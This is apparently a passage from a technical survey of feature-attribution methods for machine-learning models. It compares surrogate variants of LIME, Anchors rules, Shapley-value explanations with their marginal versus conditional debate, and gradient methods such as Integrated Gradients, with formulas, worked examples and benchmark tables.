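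A fully grown tree can match the black box on every combination of features, but with ten binary features it has 1,024 endpoints, far too many to read.

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* combines LEMON's sampling with a spline, a curve that consists of straight segments. The spline adds up hinge functions such as

$$(x-t)_+ = \begin{cases} x-t & \text{if } x>t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

each of which is flat on one side of a threshold $t$ and sloping on the other. Products of hinges can represent interactions between features. The resulting method, HF-LIME, had a typical error 65 per cent below LIME's and 32 per cent below LEMON's. Most of the improvement over LIME therefore came from the sampling, which LEMON achieves with a surrogate that is easier to read.

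Some of the remaining errors were large. At LIME's default kernel width, HF-LIME's estimates for the neural network trained on credit data typically differed from the model's probability by 0.31, compared with 0.65 for LIME, a weak baseline.

HF-LIME also loses information when it turns the spline into an attribution, because it sums the coefficients of all the hinges that involve a feature. Suppose its curve for age is a V, with one hinge that rises by 2 for each year above 40 and another that rises by 2 for each year below it. The sum gives age a score of 4, but an extra year raises the surrogate's output by 2 for a 50-year-old and lowers it by 2 for a 30-year-old. A user who sees only the score therefore does not benefit from the curve's low error.

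*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* fits an ordinary decision tree to the perturbations and converts it into a small neural network with smooth transitions in place of yes/no splits. It then adjusts all the splits together to match the black box more closely. The table gives the R-squared of four surrogates for a neural network with four hidden layers. LIME and GLIME use linear surrogates.

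| Dataset | LIME | GLIME | Ordinary tree | Neural tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.527 | 0.825 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Iris | 0.554 | 0.640 | 0.777 | 0.860 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.420 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Digits | 0.243 | 0.510 | 0.440 | 0.577 |
| Forest cover | 0.362 | 0.590 | 0.556 | 0.632 |
| California housing | 0.297 | 0.465 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.907 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
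| Ames housing | 0.865 | 0.913 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

The neural tree beat plain LIME on seven of the eight datasets but lost clearly on Ames housing, which has 80 columns. A tree may need many splits to represent small effects from so many features. GLIME beat the ordinary tree on six datasets, so better sampling again provided much of the improvement that a more flexible surrogate is supposed to provide. California housing is the exception, since no linear surrogate in the table came close to either tree.

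The neural tree's explanations were also less stable than LIME's on some data. On the digits dataset, the similarity between explanations from different runs was 0.816 for the neural tree and 0.980 for LIME. The paper argues that this variation increases the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. That would help someone who ran the method many times and scored every result, but most users will run it once.

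A neural tree is also harder to read than an ordinary one. A person can follow an input through an ordinary tree because each yes/no split sends it down one branch, whereas a smooth split sends it partly down both. At the sharpness used in the experiments, before any fine-tuning, an input half a unit past a threshold registers as 0.46, where an ordinary split would give 1. The path through the tree therefore only approximates how the surrogate works, and the surrogate itself only approximates the black box.

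ABLE, HF-LIME and the neural tree have so far outperformed other methods mainly in their developers' own tests. All three papers use tabular data, much of it from small datasets such as iris (150 flowers) and wine (178 wines). A breast cancer dataset appears in all three, but with different black boxes and neighbourhoods, so nobody can rank the methods from the published scores. The papers measure how well the surrogates fit and how stable they are, but not whether people understand them.

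### Rules with a stated range

A linear explanation doesn't show where it stops applying. LIME might give "not" a positive weight in a film review that includes "not bad". A reader could easily assume the same holds for a review with "not good", where the word has the opposite effect.

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) addressed this problem by replacing the weights with an if-then rule. An anchor is a set of conditions that the explained input meets and under which the model's prediction almost always stays the same when other features change. For the film review, the rule might be that if "not" and "bad" both appear, the model predicts a positive review. If a new review does not meet the conditions, the rule does not apply to it.

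Each rule $r$ has a precision and a coverage. In the notation of *MAnchors* (2025), which speeds up the search for such rules, the precision is

$$\text{Precision}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_x(\cdot \mid r)}\left[\mathbf{1}[f(z) = f(x)]\right]$$

A rule's precision is the share of perturbations $z$ satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as the explained input $x$. Its coverage is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule. In the AND example, the rule "A is on" has a precision of 0.5, because the output also depends on B. The rule "A and B are both on" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.25.

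Anchors looks for the rule with the greatest coverage among those that very probably meet a precision threshold, 0.95 by default. It estimates precision by sampling, but standard statistics can bound the error. For a single rule chosen in advance, about 600 perturbations are enough for 95 per cent confidence that the true precision is no more than 0.05 below the estimate. The search needs more samples because it compares many candidate rules. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a forerunner of Anchors, built its rules one condition at a time, adding whichever raised precision the most.

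In practice, coverage is handled less carefully. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) notes that calculating it can take a lot of computation, and may be impossible for text if no collection of documents is available. The default software therefore looks for the shortest rule that is precise enough, because shorter rules tend to cover more inputs.

In the Anchors developers' own user study, participants who saw anchors predicted the model's behaviour on new inputs more precisely, and with less effort, than those who saw linear explanations. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) proposes a competing way to generate rules and compares it with Anchors. All of the Anchors rules in its experiments exceeded the 0.95 precision threshold. They often had fairly high coverage for decision trees and random forests, but not for LightGBM, a more complex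 tree ensemble. For LightGBM, the competing method had higher coverage on every dataset it could run on, but it had no precision threshold, and its rules were usually only 80 to 90 per cent precise.

Anchors also trade fidelity against readability. Where a model's behaviour is complicated, a precise rule needs more conditions, and each added condition reduces the rule's coverage, the share of inputs to which it applies. Someone explaining a borderline loan decision may get a rule so specific that it describes hardly anyone except the applicant. The user can at least see this problem from the long list of conditions and the coverage close to zero.

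The stated precision still depends on how the software makes perturbations. If many of them are unrealistic, like the 19-year-old with twenty prior offences, a rule with a precision of 0.97 may be wrong much more than 3% of the time for real people.

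## The case for Shapley values

Most repairs to LIME still leave the analyst to choose a kernel and other settings by trial and error. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, objected that LIME's kernel, loss and complexity penalty are chosen heuristically and sometimes produce unintuitive attributions. They instead started from the properties an attribution should have and worked out that the Shapley value has them. They named their framework SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations).

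Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 as a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. To explain a prediction, an analyst treats the features as the team and the model's output as the earnings. For any set of features $S$, let $v(S)$ be the model's output when only those features are present. If there are $n$ features in all, feature $i$ gets

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

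where $N$ is the full set of features. The bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore a feature's average contribution over every order in which the features could be added.

In the AND example, the features can join in two orders. If A joins first, the output stays at 0 because B is still off, and if A joins second, the output rises from 0 to 1. A's average contribution is therefore 0.5, and so is B's. These contributions add up to 1, which is the output with both features on minus the output with both off. In a five-word AND, each word gets 0.2.

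### Three properties and a uniqueness theorem

Like LIME's explanation, SHAP's is a weighted sum of on/off features:

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i z'_i$$

Here $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and $\phi_0$ is the model's output when no features are present. Lundberg and Lee want this sum to have three properties. Local accuracy means the sum equals the model's output at the explained input, which is the same as completeness when $\phi_0$ is the output at the baseline. Missingness means a feature absent from the explained input gets an attribution of zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, the feature's attribution does not fall.

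Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, show that popular attribution methods for decision trees violate consistency. In their example, a tree gives a patient a risk of 80 for having both a fever and a cough, and 0 otherwise. A second tree adds 10 for any patient with a cough, so cough matters more. The older Saabas method follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each feature with the change in average output at its split. Because the first tree splits on fever first and the second on cough first, cough's Saabas attribution for a patient with both symptoms drops from 40 to 25, while its Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

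Lundberg and Lee state that only Shapley values have all three properties. Their theorem assumes that the explanation is a sum of the form above and that the analyst has already defined $v(S)$ for every set of features.

It also needs symmetry, the requirement that interchangeable features get equal attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that without symmetry, a method could always add the features in one fixed order and still have all three properties. On the AND example, adding A first would give A nothing and B the full 1. Lundberg and Lee had thought symmetry redundant, but the gap is easy to close because the 1985 theorem by H. Peyton Young that they built on includes it. Shapley's original proof used a different list of assumptions: completeness, symmetry, zero attribution for a feature that never contributes, and additivity,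 which means that the attributions for the sum of two games are the sums of the attributions for each.

### An exact match at one input

The name "local accuracy" is misleading for readers concerned with local fidelity, because the property guarantees only that the explanation matches the model at the explained input, not at nearby inputs.

On the AND example, SHAP's sum correctly gives 1 with both features on and 0 with both off. With only one feature on, it gives 0.5, while the model outputs 0. If all four combinations count equally, SHAP's R-squared is 0.333. LIME's surrogate, which has the same coefficients but a lower intercept, scored 0.667. SHAP's exact match at both-on and both-off therefore requires a worse overall fit than LIME's.

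An attribution can be far from a model's local behaviour, as an example from Lundberg and Lee's user study shows. A sickness score is 2 if a patient has both fever and cough, 5 if the patient has only one of them, and 0 if the patient has neither. For a patient with both, each symptom's Shapley value is 1. A reader would take this to mean that fever raises the score, but without the fever the score would rise from 2 to 5.

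Lundberg and Lee asked 30 people to divide the credit for this score, and the most common answer agreed much better with SHAP than with the other methods. Lundberg and colleagues later had 34 people divide a 60-point rise in risk between fever and cough in the AND tree, and an equal split was again the most popular answer. These results are evidence that people find Shapley values a fair way to divide a total, but not that people can use them to predict what the model will do next. Sarpong and Commey note that Bilodeau and colleagues have proved some reasonable requirements for attributions incompatible, so no method can meet them all.

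### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

Lundberg and Lee also showed that the kind of regression LIME uses can produce Shapley values. Their method, KernelSHAP, drops the complexity penalty and gives each perturbation $z'$ the weight

$$\pi(z') = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(n-|z'|)}$$

where $|z'|$ is the number of features still present. The weight is infinite when all the features are present and when none are, so the surrogate has to match the model exactly in those two cases. A regression on all possible perturbations then has the Shapley values as its coefficients. For AND, the two exact matches set the intercept to 0 and force the coefficients to add up to 1. Least squares splits that 1 equally, because an equal split gives the smallest total error on the two remaining combinations.

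KernelSHAP is therefore also a surrogate method, but its kernel is derived from axioms instead of a rule of thumb. That kernel isn't local. With ten features, a copy of the input missing one feature and a copy missing nine each get a weight of 0.1, while a copy missing five gets about 0.0014. LIME would give the copy missing five more weight than the copy missing nine.

The exact calculation requires $2^n$ values of $v$, which is 1,024 for ten features and over a billion for thirty. Each value may be an average over many model outputs, if the analyst fills in absent features from a sample of the data. KernelSHAP reduces the computation by fitting the regression to a random sample of feature sets, which introduces sampling error.

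Much of the recent work tries to reduce that error for a given number of evaluations. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) introduced Leverage SHAP, a version of KernelSHAP that draws sets of every size equally often instead of favouring very small and very large ones. They proved that a number of evaluations roughly proportional to $n \log n$ is enough to get close to the best possible regression fit. In their experiments, its error was about half that of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP.

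Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, replaced the linear fit with boosted decision trees. Their method trains the trees to predict $v(S)$ from a sample of feature sets and computes the trees' Shapley values exactly. It then estimates the Shapley values of the trees' prediction error and adds them as a correction. This works because Shapley values are additive, so those of $v$ equal those of the trees plus those of the prediction error. The estimates' error was up to 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's. With few evaluations, though, the trees fit badly and KernelSHAP did better.

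*PolySHAP* (2026) instead adds interaction terms to the regression, such as one for each pair of features. More terms lower the error, but the method needs at least as many evaluations as it has terms, and 60 features form 1,770 pairs. The time to solve the regression also grows with the square of the number of terms (*An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, 2026).

These estimators all approximate the exact Shapley value, and a perfect one would still return 0.5 and 0.5 for the AND. They stop explanations from changing between runs, but don't bring them any closer to the model's behaviour.

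Lundberg and colleagues' TreeSHAP computes Shapley values for decision trees without sampling feature sets. It sends all the possible feature sets down each tree together and tracks what share of the sets of each size reaches each leaf. For a model with $n$ features and $T$ trees, each with at most $L$ leaves and a depth of $D$, the running time grows with $TLD^2$, compared with $TL2^n$ for the direct calculation. TreeSHAP took 0.08 seconds to explain a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features. However, it needs access to the trees themselves, so an outside auditor who can only query a model cannot use it.

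### What an absent feature means

The uniqueness theorem takes $v(S)$ as given, but most models cannot run with a feature missing. As with LIME, something has to stand in for it, and the axioms do not settle what. Besides using one fixed baseline, there are two main options:

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] \qquad\qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

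Marginal and conditional averaging both keep the explained input's values $x_S$ for the features in $S$ and average over the other features, $X_{\bar S}$. Marginal averaging draws the other features' values from the whole data set, regardless of $x_S$. Conditional averaging draws them only from cases that share the values $x_S$. The two methods agree if the features are independent.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a two-feature example that can be put in terms of loans. Suppose a model outputs 1 for homeowners and 0 for everyone else. Half of all applicants own a home, and the same half have home insurance. The model receives both facts but ignores the insurance. For an applicant with a home and insurance, the two versions give the following results.

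| | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Average output, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Only home ownership known | 1 | 1 |
| Only insurance known | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both known | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of home ownership** | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| **Shapley value of insurance** | 0 | 0.25 |

Only the third row differs. Someone who knows that the applicant has insurance can infer that the applicant owns a home, and conditional averaging counts that inference as a contribution from insurance.

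Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but approximated these with marginal averages, which assumes that the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal version is the correct definition. The inputs to a program cause its output, so the effect of an input is how the output changes when somebody sets that input and leaves the others unchanged. Changing the insurance entry in the lender's computer does not change the output, so on this view insurance should get a value of zero. Janzing and colleagues therefore warn other researchers against "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional averages.

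*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) defends the conditional version. Like tabular LIME, marginal averaging runs the model on applicants who cannot exist, such as homeowners without insurance, and a model's output may be meaningless for inputs unlike its training data. Marginal averaging can also hide discrimination. Suppose the lender switched to a model that used only insurance. Every real applicant would get the same decision as before, but the marginal attributions for home ownership and insurance would swap, and home ownership would drop to zero. The conditional attributions would stay the same.

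Frye and colleagues similarly retrained a neural network that predicted income from census data, adding a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same prediction as the old one in 98.5 per cent of cases. Sex's marginal Shapley value, averaged over the data, fell to zero, while its conditional value hardly changed.

They also tested both versions on artificial data with a known answer. Each case had 20 correlated features, and in the outliers the first five broke the pattern. A model detected the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation would give those five features the highest attributions. Marginal values failed to rank them highest a quarter of the time with very little noise, and two thirds of the time with the most noise. Conditional values failed far less often. The test favours conditional values, though, because the outliers differ by a broken correlation, and marginal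 averaging also breaks correlations.

Janzing and colleagues answer the objection about impossible applicants by distinguishing a person's real features from the numbers entered into the model, which can describe a homeowner without insurance even if no such applicant could exist. This answer is good if the aim is to find out what the model does with its inputs, but poor if the explanation is supposed to be about real people and the model's behaviour on such inputs is arbitrary.

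Conditional Shapley values also pose a risk to people because, like the COMPAS surrogate, they could give race a large attribution in a model that never receives race as an input.

### A choice that depends on the purpose

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between the two versions a "catch-22". They share Frye and colleagues' worry about impossible inputs, but think that conditional values are no better. One problem is that the attributions depend on which columns the analyst lists, so two auditors with different lists would report different numbers. If the loan data had a third column that always matched the other two, home ownership's conditional value would fall from 0.25 to 0.167, even though neither the model nor the applicant had changed.

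Causal knowledge could remedy this. If people have insurance because they own a home, an analyst can average only over orders in which home ownership comes first, and home ownership then gets the full 0.5. Kumar and colleagues reply that this makes the explanation depend on how much the analyst knows about causes.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) answer the "catch-22" by saying they think each version is right for some purposes. Their first example uses a model that predicts loan defaults. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, then set them to the average one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. In the second example, they simulated patients' drug responses, which depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and trained a sparse linear model to predict them. The conditional ranking found more of the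 40 genes, because it shared credit among correlated genes when the model had picked only one of them.

The loan result was guaranteed. For a linear model, a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its average, so no other ranking could have done better. The result illustrates what marginal values mean but is not independent evidence for them. The gene result reflects the data more than the model, as Chen and colleagues intended. They also got marginal values to spread credit among correlated genes by training a different kind of linear model that itself spreads credit among them. A biologist could therefore change the model and keep using marginal values.

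Their distinction resolves much of the dispute. A rejected applicant who wants to know what the lender's program did should get marginal values, which Chen and colleagues consider the right choice for most explanations of models. But both versions of Shapley values still have practical problems.

### Too many Shapley values

Sundararajan and Najmi make a broader objection. Researchers have defined $v(S)$ in many ways, and the resulting attributions differ so much that the uniqueness theorem is no longer a strong argument for Shapley values. The theorem shows that there is one correct attribution for each $v$, but a user also has to know why the analyst chose that $v$.

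Sundararajan and Najmi are particularly critical of conditional Shapley values computed from the training data. If nobody else in the data has exactly the same age, income or debt as the applicant, knowing any one of these identifies the applicant. Whichever feature comes first in an ordering then gets all the credit, and averaging over the orderings gives every feature the same attribution. In a linear model of diabetes that used three of the ten available features, conditional values also gave credit to the other seven. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical attributions.

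Better estimates of the conditional distribution can avoid this failure. Frye and colleagues train a generative model to fill in the absent features, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large models pretrained on tables. The explanation then depends on a second model, and a user could easily attribute that model's mistakes to the model being explained.

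Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to replace absent features with values from a single baseline input. They prove that this method, Baseline Shapley, is the only one that satisfies a longer list of properties, which refer to the model itself instead of to $v$ and include the requirement that a feature the model ignores gets zero. The analyst still has to choose the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi see this as partly an advantage, because a lender could choose a baseline with the applicant's own age, and then no part of a refusal would be attributed to age.

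They also object that averaging over a distribution can give unequal attributions to two features that a model treats identically. If the model adds two numbers and both are 2, the attributions differ when the numbers have different averages. Janzing and colleagues reply that the attributions should differ, because the value further from its average does more to explain why the output is unusual. Their reply is convincing for anyone who wants a comparison with the average.

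### Models that do not add up

Kumar and colleagues raise another objection, which applies even when features are independent. If a model multiplies its features together and each feature averages zero, every feature gets an equal share of the output, whatever its value. They attribute this to additivity, which they consider mathematically convenient but hard to justify for models that are not sums.

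Equal shares are defensible here, since setting any one feature to its average of zero makes the whole product zero. The more serious problem is that a reader cannot tell from the shares that the features work only in combination. Lundberg and colleagues partly address this with SHAP interaction values, which separate a feature's effect alone from its effects in pairs. For the AND example, they assign 0 to A alone, 0 to B alone, and the full 1 to the pair, which correctly describes the model. The drawback is that the explanation becomes a table instead of a list, with 4,950 pairs for 100 features, and interactions among three or more features remain hidden.

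Kumar and colleagues also doubt that Shapley values help people act. In their example, a person's score is $2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Someone with $x = 1$ has the highest possible score, and $x$ gets an attribution of +2. This person might conclude that raising $x$ further would help, but it would lower the score. A defender can fairly say that the attribution only compares the person with the average and isn't meant as advice. But many users will want advice, and the attribution doesn't show them that raising $x$ would backfire. Logicians have gone further and constructed functions that, according to *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), give an irrelevant feature a higher Shapley value than a relevant one.

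Several researchers have sought a compromise between marginal and conditional values. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) multiplies the model's output by how likely the input is, so that impossible applicants count for little. Its attributions therefore no longer add up to the output alone, and adding up to the output was much of the appeal of Shapley values. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) and *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) describe other ways to account for the dependence between features.

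None of these has ended the dispute. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* describes the conditional version as standard, while *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) calls the choice unsettled and notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP use the marginal version by default. The original TreeSHAP estimated conditional averages from the training cases in each branch, so two analysts who report "SHAP values" for the same trees may have computed different quantities.

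## The case for gradient-based attribution

LIME and SHAP both explain a model by running it on altered copies of the input. A developer with access to a neural network's internals can instead differentiate the network, which gives the exact rate at which its output changes with each input feature. Supporters of gradient-based attribution argue that these derivatives describe the model directly. In the simplest case, the developer doesn't have to fit a surrogate, choose a kernel width, or run the model on implausible inputs, such as a 19-year-old with twenty prior offences.

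Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied this idea to image classifiers. Close to an image $x_0$, a smooth model is approximately linear:

$$f(x) \approx f(x_0) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x_0)\,(x_i - x_{0,i})$$

The gradient is made up of partial derivatives, each of which is the slope of the model's output with respect to one pixel value. Simonyan and colleagues' saliency maps show the size of each pixel's slope, ignoring its sign. One backward pass through the network computes every slope, whereas LIME by default runs the model on 1,000 perturbations of an image.

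They also used the maps to locate objects in a 2013 ImageNet competition, although they had trained their network only to label images. Their error rate was 46.4 per cent, compared with 29.9 per cent for the winner. The maps therefore contain information about where objects are, but this result does not show which pixels the network relied on.

The gradient gives the effect of a very small raise in income on the model's output, which is what many users of tabular LIME probably think LIME gives them.

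### Where the slope is zero

The slope at one input can miss a feature that made a large difference. Consider a model with a single input:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

Suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, even though the output would have been 0 if $x$ had been 0. Researchers call this saturation. For example, if a lender's model counts income only up to £50,000, an applicant who earns £100,000 would get an attribution of zero for income, even though income could be the main reason for the approval.

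Switching features off one at a time does not solve the problem either. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network whose output reaches its maximum once its two inputs add up to 1. If both inputs are 1, both gradients are zero, and setting either input to 0 leaves the output unchanged.

Gradient times input, another simple method, multiplies each slope by the feature's value:

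$$a_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

For a linear model, the gradient times the input is exactly what the feature adds to the total. For a saturated model, the product is zero because the gradient is zero. The product can also be far too large. If a unit outputs nothing until its input passes 10 and then outputs the excess, an input of 10.1 gives an output of 0.1 but an attribution of 10.1. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the method implicitly uses a baseline of zero. If black pixels have the value 0, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball.

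Gradients also tend to be noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, followed the slope for one pixel as they gradually added noise to a photograph. The noise was too faint for a person to see and the network's label stayed correct, but the slope changed significantly. They proposed averaging the gradients of $n$ noisy copies:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

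Noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values gave the clearest maps, and using more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. Smilkov and colleagues judged this by eye because they had no correct maps for comparison. A cleaner map is not necessarily more accurate, and they acknowledge that the scattered pixels in a raw gradient might be central to the network's decision.

SmoothGrad lacks some of the simplicity that made gradients attractive, because it samples artificial inputs and requires choosing a noise width. It also doesn't fix saturation unless the noise is large. In the one-input example at $x = 2$, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, a noisy copy would have to be five standard deviations away to reach the sloped part of the curve.

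### Adding up the slopes along a path

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by measuring the slope all the way from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it as

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The integral is the average slope of the output with respect to the feature along the straight line from $x'$ to $x$, and the factor in front is the change in the feature's value. In the saturation example with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. Multiplying the average slope of 0.5 by the change of 2 gives $x$ an attribution of 1, which is the full rise in the output.

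When two features interact, the method has to divide the credit between them. Take $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). The slope for $x_1$ equals $x_2$, which rises steadily from 0 to 1 along the line from the baseline to the input, so its average is 0.5. The same holds for $x_2$, so each feature gets 0.5. The plain gradient at (1, 1) is 1 for each.

In this example, the plain gradient correctly gives the effect of removing either feature alone, which lowers the output by 1. But the two slopes add up to 2, although the output rose by only 1 from the baseline. Integrated Gradients, like Shapley values, divides that rise equally and gives each feature 0.5. A reader who takes 0.5 to be the effect of removing a feature will underestimate that effect by half. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, proved that plain gradients, SmoothGrad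 and Integrated Gradients are also local linear approximations, so the question of which neighbourhood an explanation describes applies to them too.

Software approximates the integral with a sum over small steps. Users can check the result by comparing the sum of the attributions with the change in output. If the two aren't close, they need more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5 per cent of the change in output, though a translation network needed up to 1,000.

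The method has helped developers find faults. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts how molecules behave, and noticed that several atoms got identical attributions despite having different neighbours. The cause was a flaw in the architecture, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms. In a network that classified questions, they found that the word "charles" counted as evidence that a question was a yes/no question.

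### What the axioms rule out

Like Lundberg and Lee, Sundararajan and colleagues started from properties that an attribution should have. They did not think experiments could show which attribution method was best, because a strange result might come from the model, the altered data or the method.

| Axiom | Requirement | An example of what it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (a) | If the input and baseline differ in one feature and have different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution | Plain gradients, which give 0 in the saturation example |
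| Implementation invariance | Two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions | Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT |
| Completeness | Attributions sum to the output minus the output at the baseline | Gradient times input, which totals 2 for $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1) |
| Sensitivity (b) | A feature that the model ignores gets zero | Conditional Shapley values that credit home insurance |
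| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of two others, so are its attributions | Saliency maps that drop the sign of each slope |
| Symmetry | Interchangeable features with equal values and equal baselines get equal attributions | Paths that raise one feature before the other |

Completeness implies sensitivity (a). Eric Friedman proved that only path methods, which add up gradients along some route from the baseline to the input, always satisfy implementation invariance, completeness, sensitivity (b) and linearity. Sundararajan and colleagues later proved that, among methods that use a single route, only the one that follows a straight line also satisfies symmetry.

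The restriction to a single route matters because Shapley values with a fixed baseline satisfy all the same axioms while averaging over many routes. The two methods can disagree. For a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, given the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, while Shapley values give each number half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is "somewhat subjective". Their stronger argument is practical, since a single Shapley ordering takes 10,000 runs of the network for an image with 10,000 inputs. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) gives other sets of axioms that single out Integrated Gradients.

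Layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT pass credit backwards through the network using their own rules instead of ordinary derivatives. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) divide each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what each one contributed. This keeps the total relevance the same from layer to layer, but they acknowledge that many different rules have this property. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that layer-wise relevance propagation reduces to gradient times input when every activation function is piecewise linear. Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input, and replaces the derivative with the ratio of the change in the neuron's output to the change in its input. With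 a reference of 0, it gives the correct total of 1 in the saturation example after a single backward pass.

Both methods can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a flaw, because training could arrive at either network by chance. Their objection is convincing if an explanation is supposed to describe how outputs depend on inputs, but less so if it is supposed to reflect the model's reasoning process, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness. Two networks can reach the same answers by different steps, so their explanations could then reasonably differ.

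### The choice of baseline and path

The axioms do not specify a baseline, and the choice can completely change the attributions. For $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), using a baseline of (0, 1) instead of (0, 0) gives $x_1$ the full 1 and $x_2$ nothing. The path matters too. If it raises one feature before the other, the second gets all the credit, as in the AND example with a fixed order. All of these attributions add up to 1, so checking completeness cannot reveal a bad choice.

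Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that contains no signal and has an output near zero, such as a black image. A near-zero output is not enough, because a photograph with a tiny adversarial change could also produce one. But with a black baseline, the pixels of the black ball again get zero attribution, because they have the same values in the input and the baseline.

One reply is that every explanation compares the input with something, and it is better to make that baseline explicit. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that an explicit baseline makes clear which question the analyst is asking. For example, a climate scientist might ask why a forecast differs from the forecast for average conditions. The paper also warns that those average conditions may never occur, and that even a line between two realistic states can pass through physically meaningless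 ones. The model's gradients at such states may have little to do with its behaviour on real data.

Another reply is to average over many baselines. Expected Gradients draws them from the data, so the explanation no longer depends on any single one. *FRInGe* (2026) cites work in particle physics where averaging over background events gave more meaningful attributions than a baseline of zero. Averaging takes many more passes through the network, and *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) tries to reduce this computation by sampling baselines along a single path. *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation* (2026) points out that such averages still evaluate the model at individual points along each path, so the unrealistic blends remain.

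*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) recommends a baseline that resembles the data and lies on the model's decision boundary. The attributions then describe what moved the input away from that boundary, much as ABLE's coefficients do. In an experiment with artificial images, this baseline gave only positive attributions, as expected, while a random one gave both positive and negative ones.

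The choice of baseline may matter less for some text models. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compared four baselines on two tests, which measured the effect of leaving out the highest-ranked words and the effect of keeping only those words. All four performed very similarly, though their attributions may still have differed.

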